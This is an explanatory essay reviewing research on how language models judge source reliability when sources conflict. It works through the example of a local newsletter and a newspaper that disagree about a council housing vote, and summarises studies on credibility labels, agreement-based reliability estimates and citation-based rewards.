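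In *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, Miragoli (2024) argues that attempts to identify particular harmful systems have distracted from the structural causes of injustice. In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) includes Kay and colleagues' categories in a broader classification and adds another, the gradual erasure of non-Western concepts by models that present one worldview as neutral. Mollema also warns that any fixed list of injustices could exclude people who would describe their experiences differently. These arguments are conceptual and don't measure how often such harms occur.

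Our newsletter's problem would not count as testimonial injustice by Fricker's definition, because a model that gives it little weight for having few readers is making a mistake about evidence, not acting on prejudice against anyone's identity. Calling this an injustice would require further evidence, such as that models undervalue local news from poor towns more than equally accurate news from rich ones.

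### Facts and values

Sources can be more or less reliable about factual questions, such as whether the council approved the flats. But whether it should have approved them depends partly on how people value cheaper housing, open space and quiet streets. A source's record of correct answers can't settle that, so a model needs some other standard for representing the different views fairly.

How many people hold a view is still a matter of fact, and a model can get it wrong. Suppose 40% of the town's residents oppose the flats but wrote only 10% of the text about them. A model that copied the balance of the text would make a common opinion look like a fringe one. Surveying residents would correct this mistake, but it wouldn't show how much space each view deserves. A few families who would lose their homes might reasonably get more attention than their numbers suggest.

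Models seem to represent some people's opinions better than others'. Badhe and colleagues report that models, especially those fine-tuned with human feedback, favour the views of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. The models' answers also shift towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy people. This may partly reflect who writes online and who rates the models' answers during fine-tuning.

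Correcting that imbalance wouldn't require a model to give false claims more credit. If opponents wrongly believe that the council rejected the flats, a model can explain their objections fairly and still say that the council approved the flats.

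## What makes a model follow accuracy more closely?

To answer correctly that the council approved the flats, a model has to believe our newsletter over the newspaper. Developers can try to achieve this by telling the model about its sources when it answers, changing how it searches, or training it differently. But these methods can make the model follow accuracy more closely only if they use evidence of which sources or claims are right, and several use another measure of reputation instead.

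### Telling the model about its sources

*Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (Ge, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of using source ratings when search results disagree. The researchers turned claims that fact-checkers had already judged into yes-or-no questions and collected Google's top ten results for each. Their dataset, CONFACT, consists of the 611 questions for which GPT-4 found that some results supported the claim and others contradicted it.

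The ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC). The first method removed low-rated sources. The second ranked each paragraph by its relevance plus a multiple of its source's credibility score, so that credible sources were more likely to reach the model. The third gave the model a description of each source's bias and record without changing the selection.

| Accuracy on CONFACT | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2 | Mistral |
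|---|---|---|---|
| No information about sources | 71.4% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Low-rated sources removed | 71.5% | 78.4% | 77.7% |
| Paragraphs weighted by credibility | 67.8% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| Description of each source | 73.2% | 79.2% | 79.9% |

Describing the sources worked best, but it added only 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point improvement for Llama on another measure, the F1 score, but the improvement was only 2 to 3 points with the same prompt. Filtering had almost no effect and weighting made results worse, perhaps because the most credible source often doesn't have the most relevant evidence.

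Accuracy is also a slightly misleading measure here. Most of the claims were false, so always answering "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. A majority vote among the paragraphs scored about 80% by hardly ever answering "yes".

A trust rating can also influence a model too much. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) swapped the "high trust" and "low trust" labels on documents and left the text and the sources' names unchanged. This changed 4% to 23% of the confident verdicts of Qwen3 models, and up to 50% of the confident verdicts of a model that other researchers had trained for fact-checking. In one case, two figures from the US immigration agency's website supported a claim that the agency had removed thousands of gang members. When the same figures had a "low trust" label, the model answered that it didn't have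 enough evidence.

Su and colleagues argue that the evidence should decide the verdict, and that labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it searches further. This is sensible when the text contains evidence a reader can assess, but too strict for our two reports about the council, which simply contradict each other. If the model can't find anything else, each source's record on planning is the best reason to prefer one answer.

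They also trained models on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded the same verdict both times. In the main test, this reduced the share of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8% for a model with 4 billion parameters. It made no detectable difference for the model with 8 billion, where ordinary reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) had raised the share from 10.5% to 15.0%. In the training data, every claim with a low-trust source was false, so the model may have learned to use the label as a shortcut. Training with swapped labels weakens that shortcut but doesn't make the labels more accurate.

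### Estimating reliability from agreement

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, tried to do without human ratings. Their system asks every source the same set of questions and estimates reliability from the answers:

1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and treat the answer with the highest total as correct.
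3. Set each source's reliability, w, to the share of its answers that match the winning ones. Leave out questions that it doesn't answer.
4. Change its weight to N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources, and go back to step 2. Stop when the weights settle.

The first round is a plain majority vote, but later rounds can overturn it. In one example with six sources, the question was when the eighth season of the television series *Shameless* would start. Two sources gave November 2018, one gave the correct date of November 2017, and three had no answer. The system had used other questions to estimate the reliability of the two wrong sources at 0.26 and 0.32, and of the correct one at 0.89. Their weights were therefore 0.56, 0.92 and 4.34, so the correct answer won by 4.34 to 1.48.

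For each new question, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable and stops once it has four relevant answers. The test used nine artificial sources, each right either 90% or 10% of the time. The table shows how often Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) answered correctly on one set of questions.

| Number of bad sources out of nine | Majority vote | Estimated reliability | True reliability known |
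|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 73.7% | 74.5% |
| 4 | 63.4% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 7 | 32.7% | 55.8% | 55.8% |

The method works even though seven of the nine sources are bad because the researchers made the sources' mistakes independent, so agreement was a good sign of accuracy. Each bad source picked its wrong answers at random from nine possibilities. Two bad sources therefore gave the same wrong answer to only 0.9 × 0.9 ÷ 9 = 9% of the questions that both covered, while two good sources were both right on 81%.

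Suppose instead that each question has one tempting wrong answer, and every source that makes a mistake gives it. If all nine sources answer every question, the wrong answer wins the first vote about 98% of the time. The seven bad sources then match the winning answers about 90% of the time, and the two good ones about 12%. In the second round, each bad source has a weight of about 7 and each good one about 0.1. Further rounds reinforce the mistake. The method gives the majority more weight, as Dong and colleagues' website scores would if many sites copied the same error.

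In a test on real statements, the system estimated the reliability of two politicians and an account on X, using Google News to check their claims. Its estimates were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, while human fact-checking gave 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74. These results are encouraging, but the statements were about news that many outlets cover. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics are harder because there are few other sources to compare.

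If only one source answers a question, its answer automatically wins and counts as a match. Our newsletter would therefore get full marks for decisions that it alone reported, and so would an anonymous account for votes that it invented.

*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also estimates credibility from agreement, but between the documents the model is reading. It assumes that credible documents resemble one another more closely. It has the same weakness, because most of the documents may repeat one mistake.

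*AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a website's authority, using PageRank, a measure of prominence, as the correct answer. The best model's rankings correlated with PageRank at 0.75. On 120 questions about subjects such as medicine and current affairs, answers became more accurate when a model kept only the documents it considered most authoritative. The improvement is plausible, because a famous hospital is usually more reliable on digestion than a lifestyle blog. But filtering by PageRank would remove our newsletter however accurate it was.

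*The Synthetic Web* (2026), by contrast, generates an artificial internet and sets each site's credibility independently of how often it publishes, so a model gains nothing by trusting the sites with the most articles.

### Training models to use context well

Balanced training pairs and training against repetition, both described earlier, remove a distortion but don't show the model which source is right. Web addresses in pretraining text help a model identify a source, but don't indicate how accurate that source has been.

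In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to use credibility labels. The training set had about 15,000 examples in which each document was labeled high, medium or low. These training labels reflected only how well a document matched the question. The models also learned from explanations that GPT-3.5 wrote after being given the correct answers.

One test mixed real news with three times as many fake articles. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters got 20% of the questions right without credibility labels and 32% with them, while the version trained on labels got 61%. However, the researchers had generated the fake articles with language models and labelled them all as low in credibility, so the test shows that training can make a model follow correct labels, which somebody still has to provide. Keeping low-rated documents with their labels also worked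 better than discarding them, as we might expect from the weak results of filtering in CONFACT.

A model that learns to resist bad information may also start to ignore good information. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) address this by writing four versions of each question: one with no added context, one with a misleading hint, one with a correct hint and one with irrelevant text. For training, they found questions that a model answered correctly without added context but wrongly after a misleading hint. They trained the model to prefer the correct response over the wrong one in all four versions, with equal weight on each.

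The table shows how often a misleading hint turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and how accurate the models were with a correct hint.

| | Qwen3 (4B): misled | Qwen3 (4B): accuracy with correct hint | Llama 3.2 (3B): misled | Llama 3.2 (3B): accuracy with correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 35.0% | 98.1% | 31.5% | 78.5% |
| Warning in the prompt | 18.3% | 96.5% | 21.6% | 77.2% |
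| Training on misleading hints only | 19.1% | 95.4% | 23.3% | 56.4% |
| Training on all four versions | 16.3% | 98.1% | 20.6% | 80.0% |

Training on misleading hints alone made Llama much worse at using correct ones, but training on a balanced mix of misleading and correct hints avoided this. A simple warning gave the model most of the same resistance to misleading hints, with little downside. Larger models were less easily misled, although hints still changed 10.5% of GPT-5.5's correct answers.

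This method does use information about accuracy, because the researchers knew the right answers. It doesn't teach the model which sources are reliable, because the correct and misleading hints came from the same kinds of source, such as lecture notes and forum replies. The model has to work out the answer itself, which is possible in arithmetic but not for facts such as how a council voted.

### Rewarding models for checking

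Reinforcement learning for search usually rewards a model for reaching the right answer, however it got there. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) reports that agents did better on four difficult search tests when the reward also covered how well they supported and connected their claims. *ToE* (2026) describes an agent that learns where to look next. Its options include academic papers, fact-checking sites and a search for counter-evidence.

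Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, focus on whether citations are independent. Of 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that had passed a correctness check, 33.2% cited several pages that traced back to too few independent origins.

Their remedy is a small model that scores each answer from 1 to 7. It checks in turn whether the main claim has a relevant citation, whether at least two sources support it, and whether those sources are independent. It then checks whether the answer recognises disagreements and handles them properly. The score depends on which check the answer fails first.

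Training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on this reward alone raised its average score from 2.83 to 4.19, as judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of the improvement was in basic citation, with the number of answers lacking a proper citation for the main claim falling from 186 to 20 out of 512. Among answers that cited at least two supporting sources, the share with independent support rose only from 57% to 65%. The study didn't test whether the answers became more accurate.

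Checking for independence adds evidence about accuracy. But when sources conflict, the last check is whether the answer considered their authority, which can make reputation count again. In our example, an answer that cited only the council's minutes would fail the second check and score 2, even though the minutes are the best evidence available. A reward for primary evidence would have to allow for cases where one document is enough.

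### Who rates the sources?

Any method that uses ratings depends on whoever sets them. Su and colleagues combined MBFC's ratings with a manual list of about 150 sites and rules based on the endings of web addresses. Such rules can cover a small site that nobody has reviewed, but an address ending doesn't show how accurate the site has been. MBFC's credibility ratings also depend partly on prominence.

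Asking ordinary readers to judge sources may not be better. CONFACT's annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral, but they also trusted 69.8% of the misleading sources that MBFC considers unreliable.

Ge and colleagues tried to rate the missing sources automatically by searching Google for information about each publisher and having a language model summarise it. This did not clearly help overall. A search for a small source may find almost nothing, and what it finds will mostly reflect the source's reputation.

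A more direct approach is to check some of the source's claims. If a rater compared 20 of the newsletter's planning reports with council minutes and found 19 correct, its true reliability on planning would plausibly lie between 75% and almost 100%. That range is wide, but it excludes the newspaper's 60%. A rater could also start from the record of similar newsletters. If those newsletters average 80%, and we count that as ten checks, the estimate becomes (8 + 19)/(10 + 20) = 90%. If raters published the claims they checked, a newsletter could dispute a mistake.

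A system can instead judge each claim. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) breaks documents into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. A language model scores the credibility of each statement, and the system builds its answer from statements that are both credible and relevant. Jiang and colleagues added false information to the documents and report better results than existing methods on three sets of questions that require several steps of reasoning.

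Scoring individual statements avoids penalising a source for being small, and it allows for a source that is right about one thing and wrong about another. But the model that scores the statements may have learned the majority's mistakes. It also has little basis for scoring "the council approved the flats" above "the council rejected the flats" unless it can find the minutes.
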